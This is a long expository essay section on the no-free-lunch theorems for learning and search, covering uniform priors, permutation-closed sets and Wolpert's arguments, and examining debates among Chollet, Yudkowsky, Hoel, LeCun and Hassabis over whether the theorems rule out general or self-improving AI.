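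Empirical risk minimization is a standard model-dependent method. It picks the rule in F that makes the fewest errors on the training set. If the n training examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

√(ln |F| / (2n))

where |F| is the number of rules in F. With 10,000 examples and a million candidate rules, the difference is less than 3 percentage points, whatever the distribution.

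The comparison is only with the rules in F. If they are all bad, the method will find a bad rule, even if it is nearly the best in F. Putting every possible rule into F does not solve the problem. With 40 yes/no features, the bound would then stay above 1, and so guarantee nothing, until the training set had about 380 billion examples.

However, the number of rules does not always matter. Suppose a bowl is tasty exactly when it is below some unknown temperature. There are infinitely many such rules, one for each threshold, but a formula in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David implies that 37 random bowls are enough to get the error down to 10% with 95% probability. This holds for every threshold and every distribution of temperatures. The problem is easy because we assume that there is a single threshold, which the 37 bowls do not establish.

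An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows how much a learner's predictions depend on its model. The learner has to find a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 18. In the data, the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. One model contains the 361 functions of the form ax + b. The only one that fits the data is f(x) = x, which predicts 0 at x = 0. Another model contains the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. One of these also fits all three points, but it predicts 9 at x = 0. The models are equally large, so the guarantee is equally strong for both. The guarantee limits overfitting, in which a rule does much worse on new data than on the training data, but it doesn't help the learner choose between the models.

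The guarantee is compatible with the result of Wolpert and Schaffer, as a comparison with the opposite method shows. That method picks the rule in F with the most training errors. As the data grow, its error approaches that of the worst rule in F, while the error of the normal method approaches that of the best. Under the uniform prior, both methods have an expected error of 1/2 on unseen cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that these results conflict only if the best and worst rules differ much. Under this prior the labels are random, so any rule fixed in advance is right about half the time. With 40 yes/no features, its error on all of the roughly one trillion possible cases typically differs from 1/2 by less than one in a million. The best and worst rules in a moderately sized F then both have errors very close to 1/2, so it hardly matters which of them a method finds.

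Wolpert also objects that a large training set, a low training error and a restricted model do not, even together, make a low off-training-set error probable. The guarantees take the true labelling as given and describe how often random training sets mislead the learner. Someone with one particular training set instead needs to know which labellings are probable given that data.

If labels are random, a rule fixed in advance gets 20 different cases right about once in a million trials, so the data are rarely misleading in this way. But even after such a success, the rule's expected error on unseen cases is still 1/2. The 20 successes count in the rule's favour only under a prior that gave the rule some chance of being good.

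Sterkenburg and Grünwald hold that choosing a model expresses an assumption of this kind. If we have reason to believe that F contains a good rule, we also have reason to believe that minimizing training errors will find one nearly as good. No comparable argument supports maximizing training errors. This justifies the method relative to the model, which needs its own justification. They accept that one can keep asking for reasons without end, and that doing so soon leads out of machine learning and back to Hume's problem.

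Method and model are not always easy to separate. A large neural network can represent almost any function from inputs to outputs, so choosing one as the model rules out very little. Much of the bias seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data perfectly.

A self-improving system that computes its model from the training data alone is still a data-only learner. But a model that comes from an engineer who knows the subject, or from measurements outside the training set, carries extra information about the problem, like the tip about a clear station in the radio example.

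## What the theorems require of the distribution over problems

Premise 1 gives every problem the same weight, and this assumes more than it seems to. A uniform prior gives each function the probability 1/|Y|<sup>|X|</sup>, which is a product with one factor per candidate:

P(f) = 1/|Y| × 1/|Y| × … × 1/|Y|  (|X| factors)

If the prior splits into factors in this way, the values at different points are independent, so seen cases carry no information about unseen ones.

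The uniform prior makes some properties of a problem almost certain, even though it can look like a plain statement of ignorance. For a radio with a thousand dial positions, it gives a probability of more than 99.8% that between 450 and 550 of them are clear. Jansen (2012), in *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics*, considers functions that give each of 2<sup>40</sup> candidates a score from 0 to 255. Fewer than one in 10<sup>2,000,000,000,000</sup> of these functions can be written as a Java program of up to a gigabyte, so a uniform prior puts almost all its weight on functions that no program of that size can compute.

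Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that adopting the uniform prior amounts to explicitly assuming that learning is impossible, so all learners unsurprisingly tie under it. They trace the point to George Boole, who observed in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, earlier draws do not change what to expect from later ones. They also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who extended the prior to infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Under the extended prior, a sequence has probability 1 of being one that no program can generate, and in Schurz's view, people who adopt this prior are "a priori certain that the world is irregular".

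Defenders of the theorems have correctly answered that the results do not need an exactly uniform prior. Wolpert and the critics Rao, Gordon and Spears both found other priors under which methods perform equally well on average. But the results do not hold for all priors, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the priors that qualify may, like the uniform one, be unfavorable to induction. Judging this exchange requires knowing exactly which priors qualify.

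### Closure under permutation

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that when the objective function is drawn uniformly at random from a set F, all search algorithms perform equally over F, by every measure of performance, if and only if F is closed under permutation. F is closed under permutation if relabelling the candidates in any way turns every function in F into a function that is also in F. The three radio functions with exactly one clear position, 100, 010 and 001, form a closed set. The pair 100 and 010 does not, because swapping positions 2 and 3 turns 010 into 001.

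In a short proof, Jansen assumes that F is closed. Given two deterministic algorithms a and b and any function f in F, Jansen constructs a function g on which b obtains exactly the scores that a obtains on f.

1. Algorithm a first queries some candidate x<sub>1</sub>, and b first queries x<sub>1</sub>′. Let g(x<sub>1</sub>′) = f(x<sub>1</sub>).
2. Both algorithms have now seen the same score, which determines their next queries, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>′. Let g(x<sub>2</sub>′) = f(x<sub>2</sub>).
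3. Continue until no candidates are left. The function g has the same scores as f on relabelled candidates, so it belongs to F.

Starting from g and exchanging the roles of a and b leads back to f, so the functions in F pair off one to one and the two algorithms have the same average.

Now suppose F is not closed, so it contains some function f but not a relabelled version g. Let algorithm a query all the candidates in a fixed order, and let algorithm b query them in the relabelled order, so that b would get the same list of scores from g as a gets from f. Suppose the performance measure gives one point for exactly that list and nothing for any other. Algorithm a earns the point only on f, so its average over F is 1/|F|. Algorithm b could earn it only on g, which is not in F, so its average is 0.

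This performance measure is contrived, and few users would care about it. When a set is not closed, some pair of algorithms performs differently on it under some measure, but a given pair may still tie under the measure that matters in practice. Igel's review chapter *No Free Lunch Theorems* describes work by Whitley and Rowe on such ties. In the radio example, the fixed order and the adaptive rule tie on the set containing 010 and 001, since each finds a clear signal on one of the two. The set isn't closed, and a program that queries positions 2 and 3 succeeds on both.

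Users would care about the difference that appears when the signal never gets worse as the dial turns up. Four of the eight functions (000, 001, 011 and 111) are non-decreasing. A program can look for a clear signal at position 1 or position 3.

| Functions | Position 1 is clear | Position 3 is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Non-decreasing: 000, 001, 011, 111 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Added by relabelling: 010, 100, 101, 110 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
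| All eight | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Closing the set under permutation means adding every relabelled version of its members. Here that adds the other four functions and makes the algorithms' average performance equal again. Starting at position 3 was an advantage because the position numbers were linked to the scores, and a closed set has no such link.

Equal performance need not be poor performance. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, Igel and Toussaint (2004) give the average number of queries before an algorithm finds one of n desirable candidates, over all functions with exactly n of them:

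(|X| + 1) / (n + 1)

With a thousand dial positions and one clear signal, every algorithm needs 500.5 queries on average. With 99 clear signals, it needs about 10.

### When some functions are likelier than others

The theorem for closed sets still requires equal probabilities within F. Igel and Toussaint removed this restriction. They group functions by histogram, which records how many candidates receive each score but not which ones. All search algorithms perform equally, by every measure, if and only if any two functions with the same histogram have the same probability. For the three-position radio, this means

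P(001) = P(010) = P(100) and P(011) = P(101) = P(110)

and there is no restriction on how probable each group is. Each histogram group is a closed set, so all algorithms tie within it, and they still tie when one combines the groups with any weights.

Priors that meet this condition can be far from uniform. If each position is clear with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then 111 has probability 0.729 and 000 has probability 0.001. English had already proved that all search algorithms tie when the scores are independent and all have the same distribution.

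But independence is not necessary. Suppose the four possible numbers of clear positions, from zero to three, are equally likely, as are all functions with the same number. Then 000 and 111 each have probability 1/4, and the other six functions have probability 1/12 each. A clear signal at position 1 raises the probability of one at position 2 from 1/2 to 2/3, and does the same for position 3. The first result therefore carries information about the untested positions, but there is no reason to search one before the other. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) makes the same point about closed sets in general. Even someone who knows how many untested candidates have each score must treat every arrangement of those scores as equally likely.

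A learner, by contrast, can exploit this prior. After seeing one clear position, a learner that predicts "clear" for the other two has an expected error of 1/3, and one that predicts "noise" has an expected error of 2/3. The condition for search is therefore too weak to give all learners the same expected error, so defenders of premise 1 cannot rely on it for the learning theorem.

For yes/no labels and zero-one loss, all learners have the same expected loss on unseen cases after every incomplete training set only if the prior over labellings is uniform. When a training set leaves out a single case, two labellings fit it. If one were more probable, a learner that predicted it would do better, so the two must be equally probable. Changing one label at a time can turn any labelling into any other, so all labellings must have the same probability.

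Other priors can produce a tie at one amount of data but not at another. If 000, 011, 101 and 110 are equally likely, then after one case is seen, each of the other two is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but seeing two cases determines the third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's charge is therefore strongest for learning, where a tie after every training set rules out all learning. For search, the theorem requires only that no untested candidate is a better choice than another.

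### How many sets qualify?

In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint count the closed sets. Every closed set consists of complete histogram groups, so counting closed sets means counting the ways to choose groups. There are

C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|)

groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With three positions and two scores there are 4 groups, so 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed, or about 6%. With four positions, 31 of 65,535 are closed, or about 0.05%. With eight, the figure is 511 out of roughly 10<sup>77</sup>. For priors, Igel and Toussaint find that a randomly chosen distribution meets their condition with probability zero. According to *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), the rarity of closed sets in realistic settings led many researchers to conclude that the theorems matter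 little in practice.

The count alone does not support that conclusion, because the inference assumes that every set of functions is equally likely to be the one that matters. That is like tossing a fair coin for each function to decide whether the world contains it. This assumption is a uniform prior over sets of problems, so it is open to an objection similar to the one critics of the no-free-lunch theorems raise against a uniform prior over problems.

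A set of functions chosen by coin tosses is also almost useless to a search program. With 20 positions and two scores there are about a million functions, and a random set contains about half of them. The share of its functions that are clear at position 1 typically differs from the share that are clear at position 2 by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So search programs come very close to tying on a typical set, even though it doesn't meet the exact condition for a tie.

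Igel and Toussaint saw that the closed sets, though rare, might be the important ones, so they offered a better argument. In most real problems, some candidates are neighbours, and there are limits on how sharply the score changes between them. Suppose a radio's positions have scores from 0 to 10, neighbouring scores never differ by more than 3, and the scores on some problems cover the full range. Relabelling can put a position with score 0 next to one with score 10, which breaks the limit, so the set is not closed. A cap on the number of local minima (candidates that score lower than all their neighbours) also breaks closure if the cap is below the largest number that relabelling could produce.

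This argument depends on facts about the problems that can be learned only by observation, such as how clarity changes as a real dial turns. It also doesn't show how large the differences between algorithms are, and *No Free Lunch Theorems* concedes that they may be negligible. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) go further and propose a specific alternative, a universal prior that favours functions with short programs.

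### Wolpert's reply

Wolpert argues that a non-uniform distribution over real problems is not by itself a reason to prefer one algorithm to another. If the adaptive rule beats the fixed order under some prior, swapping P(001) and P(010) gives a prior under which the fixed order wins.

Wolpert turns this symmetry into a further theorem by averaging over priors as well as problems. Let π be a prior, N the number of possible functions and s(a, f) the score of algorithm a on function f. If one averages uniformly over all priors, every function has the same mean probability, 1/N, because nothing in the collection of all priors distinguishes one function from another. So

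average over π of Σ<sub>f</sub> π(f) × s(a, f) = (1/N) × Σ<sub>f</sub> s(a, f)

The right-hand side is the average under the uniform prior, which is the same for every algorithm. An algorithm that does better than another on some collection of priors must do correspondingly worse on the rest. Wolpert concluded in 1996 that uniform priors are "the average case" and that the burden of proof lies with the user of an algorithm. Users who cannot show that the true prior favours their algorithm have no formal justification for using it.

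The reply succeeds against anyone who argues directly from "the world has structure" to "my method will work". For example, starting at position 3 is better if signals never decrease but worse if they never increase. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report a distinction that Giraud-Carrier and Provost drew in 2005 between a weak and a strong assumption of machine learning. The weak assumption is that problems come from a non-uniform distribution, and the strong assumption is that we know this distribution, explicitly or implicitly, to a useful approximation. Wolpert argues that the weak assumption is not enough to show that a particular method will work.

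However, a user may need much less than the full prior to choose between the two algorithms. Suppose we know only that clarity changes in one direction along the dial, and that the two directions are equally likely. If the four functions for each direction are equally likely too, positions 1 and 3 are equally good places to start. But 001 is more probable than 010 (1/8 compared with 0), and knowing this is enough to choose the adaptive rule, which finds a clear signal with probability 3/4, compared with 5/8 for the fixed order.

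The theorem about averaging over priors adds little to the original one. Picking a prior at random and then drawing a problem from it gives every problem the same probability, as the uniform prior already did. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the step from problems to priors "clearly inconclusive" because the old objection still applies: nobody has given a reason to weight all priors equally. Most of the priors in this average also have almost no structure. With 20 positions, the chances of a clear signal at positions 1 and 2 typically differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point under a randomly picked prior, just as they do with a random set. Strongly structured priors, such as one limited to non-decreasing functions, are a tiny share of the total.

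The equality also holds only for one problem at a time. If two problems come from the same randomly picked prior, the first carries a little information about the second. With the three-position radio, seeing one whole function raises the probability that the next is identical from 1/8 to 2/9. A program that starts the second problem at a position that was clear in the first then succeeds on its first try with probability 5/9. With 20 positions, the gain over 1/2 is less than one in a million, so this effect matters little unless the weighting of priors favours structure.

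Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert must justify the uniform weighting, since he is the one claiming that algorithms are equivalent. They also doubt that a prior over all learning problems has a clear meaning. If it expresses degrees of belief, there is no single neutral choice. For example, after a clear radio signal at the first position, the probability of a clear signal at the second is 1/2 if all functions are treated as equally likely, but 2/3 if all numbers of clear positions are. Wolpert seems to have in mind physical chances, which someone who knew enough physics and human psychology could calculate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to believe that the universe has such a distribution of learning problems, or that it would be uniform.

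Both sides are partly right about the burden, because Wolpert made two claims of different strength. In 1992 he argued that a priori reasoning cannot show how to generalize, because it cannot rule out a universe of maximum disorder. This claim requires only that such a universe is possible. His 1996 claim, that there are no a priori distinctions between learning algorithms, requires weighting all problems equally, and he gives no independent support for that weighting. The argument against self-improvement requires more than either claim, because it treats the equal-weight average as a measure of what a system can achieve.

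### Almost no free lunch

Considering only simple functions, without saying how probable each one is, does not fully avoid these difficulties. In *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001), Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem that uses no average and no prior. They start with one function f and one algorithm, which may be very good at finding the highest score of f, and construct many similar functions on which the algorithm almost certainly fails.

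The candidates are strings of n bits, and f gives each a score from 0 to N − 1. As Jansen states the theorem, there are at least N<sup>2<sup>n/3</sup>−1</sup> functions, with scores from 0 to N, on which the algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − 2<sup>−n/3</sup> of failing to find the highest score within 2<sup>n/3</sup> queries. According to *No Free Lunch Theorems*, these functions differ from f on at most 2<sup>n/3</sup> candidates. The proof is easy to follow with n = 30, which gives about a billion candidates.

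1. Divide the candidates into blocks that share their first 20 bits. This gives about a million blocks of 1,024 candidates each.
2. Run the algorithm on f for 1,024 queries. It can enter at most 1,024 blocks, so there is some block that it enters with a probability of at most 1/1,024.
3. Change f only inside that block. Give one candidate there the new top score N, and give the others any scores below N.
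4. Until the algorithm enters the block, the new function looks exactly like f, so the algorithm behaves as before. It therefore finds the new top score with a probability of at most 1/1,024.

There are so many bad functions because the scores in step 3 can be chosen freely. Most of these functions are complicated inside the block, but exponentially many are only slightly more complex than f, by an amount that grows at most in proportion to n. This is true whether complexity is measured by evaluation time, circuit size or the length of the shortest program. For example, a program for f becomes a program for a bad function if we add one instruction that returns N when the candidate is a particular 30-bit string. Specifying the string takes 30 bits, and there are 1,024 choices within the block.

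So an algorithm may still fail on some functions of low complexity. But the theorem does not show that algorithms perform equally well over simple functions, and the bad functions it constructs are hard for a reason that has little to do with the algorithm. If a single top score is equally likely to be at any of a billion candidates and the other scores give no clue to its location, then by Igel and Toussaint's formula every algorithm needs about half a billion queries on average. A self-improving program that can't find the top score is at no disadvantage to other programs that lack the same information.

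The theorem also counts anything short of the highest score as failure. An algorithm that reliably finds the best candidate of f will usually still find that same candidate after the change. If that candidate scored N − 1, the algorithm misses the new maximum by one point. Missing the maximum matters for a safe with one correct combination, but hardly at all for a delivery route a minute longer than the best one.

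Igel takes the result as a warning against generalizing from benchmarks, since an algorithm can do well on a test function and badly on another that closely resembles it. The same risk applies to a program that evaluates its own rewrites on a fixed set of test functions. Droste, Jansen and Wegener conclude that search methods succeed only on functions that give "the right hints" about where good candidates are.

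## Whether the theorem rules out general self-improvement

People who use the theorem against general intelligence rarely rely on it alone. Their arguments usually mix four claims:

- No method is best on all problems.
- Any gain on some problems costs as much on others.
- Finite resources force a system to specialize.
- A system's abilities depend on its surroundings as well as on its own design.

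The theorem shows that no method is best on all problems, since a method that never did worse than its rivals and sometimes did better would have a higher average, which the theorem rules out. It also shows that gains and losses cancel, but only when every problem is counted equally. It doesn't support the claims about resources and surroundings, which need their own evidence.

### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

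In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the idea in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay and answers it point by point. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had long argued that such an explosion could happen.

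Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that the theorem proves this because no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and that humans are specialized in being human just as an octopus is specialized in being an octopus.

In the rest of the essay, Chollet argued from observation. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use eight limbs, and noted that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human abilities. He inferred that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily more intelligent just by tuning its brain. He added that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks, which is why science, in his view, has made only linear progress.

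Without the theorem, Chollet's essay would lose its proof that general intelligence cannot exist, but its points about bodies, upbringing and bottlenecks would be unaffected. The theorem doesn't favour specialists, because when every problem counts equally, a method that suits human life has the same average performance as one that suits nothing in particular. Chollet could have inferred that a successful method must fit the problems it is used on, but those problems may form a very broad class.

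The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017, called the theorem a "trivial" statement about random instances of an optimization problem. He thought citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Aaronson found some valuable criticism in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, and he considered Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's on the other side. The complaint about impossibility applies less to the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of the essay, which has the milder title *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*.

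Some readers of the essay attributed more to the theorem than it proves. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion, one participant said the theorem shows that no intelligent algorithm outperforms random search on most problems. But a method can have the same average as random search and still beat it on most problems. Suppose exactly one of a radio's ten positions is clear and a program can try nine. A program that always skips position 10 is certain to succeed on nine of the ten possible problems, while random search has only a 90% chance on each.

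### Degrees of generality in a structured world

Yudkowsky's main answer to the theorem is an example in which several rules predict a sequence of heads (H) and tails (T). The simplest rule gives heads a probability of 0.73 on every flip, whatever has happened so far. The next is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads the probability

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

This is the correct probability for someone who starts out believing that every frequency of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It equals 1/2 before the first flip and 5/6 after four heads in a row.

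Yudkowsky's third predictor is a human, who can also notice that a sequence such as HTTHTTHTT repeats. A simple program could do the same by following Laplace's rule until it finds a short cycle that has repeated many times without exception. The table shows each predictor's long-run share of correct guesses if it always guesses the side to which it assigns the higher probability and breaks ties with a coin toss.

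| Source of the sequence | Fixed 0.73 rule | Laplace's rule | Pattern-finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| Repeating HTT | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Repeating HT | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| All sequences equally likely | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Laplace's rule works on a wider range of coins than the fixed rule and does only slightly worse on the 73% coin. It sometimes guesses tails on that coin in the early rounds, but over an unlimited number of flips it makes, on average, only about 1.1 more mistakes than the fixed rule. On the 7% coin, the fixed rule makes 86 more mistakes than Laplace's rule in every hundred flips. Yudkowsky concedes that the fixed rule's early advantage could matter if the first few flips were very important.

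Yudkowsky calls this an informal ordering, from rules that do well in few environments to rules that do well in many of the kinds the real world is likely to produce. At the top he places Solomonoff induction, an ideal method based on the universal prior that no computer can carry out in full. A higher rule can still do worse than a lower one in some environments. On the alternating sequence, Laplace's rule does worse than the fixed rule because after each head it predicts another.

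Suppose a program starts with the fixed rule, replaces it with Laplace's rule, and then replaces that with the pattern-finder. It would do well on all four structured sources instead of one, but its average over all sequences would still be 50%. Someone who accepts premise 2, that general ability means this average, has to conclude that the program's general ability has not improved.

The example assumes that regularities tend to continue. Yudkowsky acknowledges that recognizing the pattern would be useless in a universe where a thousand perfect alternations were as likely to end at the next flip as to continue. This assumption is stronger than the assumption that the world has structure, which Wolpert rightly considers insufficient for choosing a method. But it requires much less than knowing which structure one will face, since the pattern-finder doesn't need to know the coin's bias or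 the length of the cycle in advance. Hume's problem of induction still applies, but Chollet can't consistently use it as an objection, because his own evidence about feral children and the pace of science supports a forecast only if the future resembles the past.

The same reasoning applies to much more capable systems. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Steven Byrnes describes an AI that prints a brilliant original paper every few minutes, covering every field of science. Such a system would be compatible with the theorem, because inventing technology is nothing like guessing the values of a randomly generated function.

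Yudkowsky supplied the better rules in his example himself, so the example does not show that a program could find them. Formal results on self-modifying agents address that question more directly.

### Where the losses fall

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made the most ambitious version of the claim about trade-offs in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, an essay first published in July 2017 and later updated. Hoel did not want to rely directly on the mathematics because the theorem covers all possible problems without weighting them by how likely they are. He instead proposed a broader "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, engineering and intelligence, in which adapting a brain or network to one task implicitly makes it worse at another.

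Hoel argues mainly by analogy with a "superorganism" that would be fitter in every environment than any existing species. It would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that such an organism can be defined but not built. He likewise thinks no single network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan world domination.

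The theorem requires that losses balance gains, but it does not determine where the losses fall. Suppose a million of the 2<sup>100</sup> possible sequences of 100 coin flips follow patterns that occur in practice.

1. A predictor keeps a list of the million sequences and crosses off those that no longer fit the record. It guesses whatever the majority of the remaining ones predict.
2. On any of the million, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining list. The predictor therefore makes at most 19 mistakes and gets at least 81 of its 100 guesses right.
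3. Its average over all 2<sup>100</sup> sequences is still 50, so it must do worse than chance on the rest. The total it has to give back is at most 50 guesses for each of the million sequences, or 50 million guesses.
4. There are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> other sequences, so the average loss on each is less than 4 × 10<sup>−23</sup> of a guess.

A person who never encounters the other sequences loses nothing. Even someone who drew them at random would have to predict more than 10<sup>22</sup> of them before the expected loss reached one guess.

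Losses can also fall on problems that people care about. The fixed 0.73 rule avoids about one mistake on one kind of coin and makes 86 extra mistakes per hundred flips on another. The theorem allows both this result and the nearly lossless gain on a million sequences, because it constrains only the total. Researchers have to measure whether two real tasks compete, for instance by training one system on the first task alone and another on both tasks with the same resources, then comparing them on the first.

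Hoel offers some evidence of this kind. He cites work by Julian Togelius, who builds programs that play computer games. No program in that work did well across the full selection of games. The programs were few and fairly simple, though, and Hoel has since qualified the lesson he drew from them. He accepts that individual agents now do very well at many tasks without switching between specialized modules. He expects to see human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, but still believes true superintelligence is impossible.

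A commenter on Hoel's essay pointed out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of tasks, and that it is possible to build an algorithm that is useless at everything. There may be a boundary at which every improvement at one task makes a system worse at another. But a system that hasn't reached the boundary can improve at many tasks at once, and the theorem doesn't show that humans or present machines have reached it. Hoel's superorganism would have to beat every specialist at its own specialty, which is far more than general self-improvement requires.

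Biological trade-offs may also be a poor guide to artificial ones. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues this in reply to Hoel and to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had made a similar argument to Hoel's. It gives the example of a program that rearranges itself for one task and then changes back, which an animal cannot do with its body.

None of this refutes Hoel's principle as a hypothesis about real tasks. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the theorems as uninteresting here, since nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments, but it asks whether a more restrictive theorem might be true and whether generalizing intelligence might simply be very hard. A result of that kind would threaten general self-improvement in a way that the no-free-lunch theorems do not.

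### "General" and "universal" intelligence

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) avoids the problem with his 2017 argument by defining intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account a system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalize. Once the scope is fixed, average performance over all possible problems no longer matters. A system can become more intelligent over the chosen tasks by needing less experience to learn each one, however it performs on other tasks. According to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), Chollet thought that AI had progressed mainly on specific tasks such as chess, and that a truly intelligent system would have to handle general ones.

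By 2025 Chollet was treating general intelligence as something to measure and build. In his invited talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) called for tests of how well AI systems can explore unfamiliar environments and acquire new skills efficiently, "as humans do". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his complaint that the AI field had blurred the line between memorized skills and true general intelligence. According to an automatic summary on Summify, Chollet's own laboratory is prioritizing recursive self-improvement and aims to remove humans from the improvement loop. The summary is weak evidence of the laboratory's plans, but such an aim would not contradict Chollet's 2017 essay, which argued that self-improving systems are common and do not improve explosively.

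A similar dispute broke out in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that the concept makes "absolutely no sense". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people seem general to themselves but are highly specialized. He cited chess, where machines easily beat people because people lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves.

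Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted what he took to be the theorem's practical lesson, that any finite system must specialize to some degree around the distribution it is learning. But he argued that a general system's architecture could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)", and that human brains and large AI models approximate such systems. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

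LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They took universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis used the term, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task with enough time and resources. They argued that humans can do neither. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to general-purpose computers, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

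Hassabis's claim about learning "anything computable" is correct but weaker than it sounds. Every function with finitely many inputs is computable, since a program can store its values as a list. The claim therefore covers labellings with no pattern. A system can learn one of these only by seeing every case and memorizing the answers, and the theorems do not rule that out.

The reply about a tiny sliver is also correct, but it applies to every physical system. As Jansen's calculation about Java programs illustrates, any such system can handle only a negligible share of all possible functions. An octopus, a human and any machine that surpassed both would all score practically zero by this standard, so it can't show whether a system has improved or that improvement is impossible.

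The theorem does not apply automatically to universal intelligence either. As *Superintelligence is a free lunch* explains, the measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 adds up an agent's performance on all problems but gives simpler problems more weight. These unequal weights let some agents score higher than others. Humans may still score poorly, as Hoel believes, but that would leave plenty of room for improvement.

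Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, and that writing a much stronger program is no longer difficult. This shows that human ability is not an upper limit for machines, and LeCun agrees. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as expecting machines to surpass people eventually "in all domains where humans are intelligent". Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* reports that he considers human-level machine intelligence possible but hates the term "artificial general intelligence". His dispute with Hassabis is therefore largely about whether to call human-like abilities "general".

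### What follows from finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a substantive argument for specialization. They reject any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable, both because of the theorem and because energy is limited. A system that concentrates a finite amount of energy on a finite set of tasks should outperform one that spreads the same amount over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task would approach zero.

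The energy argument is distinct from the theorem, though it has been presented as another way of framing it. Under the theorem for search, all methods tie even with unlimited computation between queries. The energy argument depends entirely on a limited budget, and its conclusion is that specialists win. It could be sound even if the theorem had no application.

The argument is weaker when the tasks have more in common. Suppose each of ten tasks requires 90 units of training that would serve all ten and 10 units that serve only that task. A specialist in one task needs 100 units, ten separate specialists need 1,000, and a single system that learns all ten tasks needs 190. With 100 units, a specialist is better at its own task than a system trained on all ten. With 190 units, the general system is as good as a specialist at each task. An infinite list of tasks would still require more training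 than any system could receive, so the argument does rule out mastering everything computable. But general self-improvement requires only a wide range of tasks, and a self-improving system might also reduce the training needed for each one.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a shared structure can help each other. They worry about negative transfer, in which training on one task harms performance on another because the two compete for the same capacity. They expect a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to be worse at predicting protein shapes than a specialist such as DeepMind's AlphaFold. They allow an exception for a system that specializes internally, for instance by routing each task to a different part of itself. This exception is large because a system that could add such parts whenever it needed them would be improving generally by any ordinary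 standard.

The paper also cites the difficulty of planning. In the worst case, even simple planning problems quickly become intractable, so a planner that must handle arbitrary environments may need enormous computation. An agent that restricts its environments and goals can exploit their structure and avoid the worst case. This result concerns computing time, which the no-free-lunch theorem for search does not cover. It is a reason to expect broad competence to require a lot of computation, though how much depends on how often real problems resemble the worst case.

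The advantage of specialists also doesn't have to be large. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* grants that, for any general algorithm, one could probably use the same resources to build a better one for a single problem. But it points out that this does not establish how much better the specialist would be. On the 73% coin, the specialist's total advantage over Laplace's rule was about one guess.

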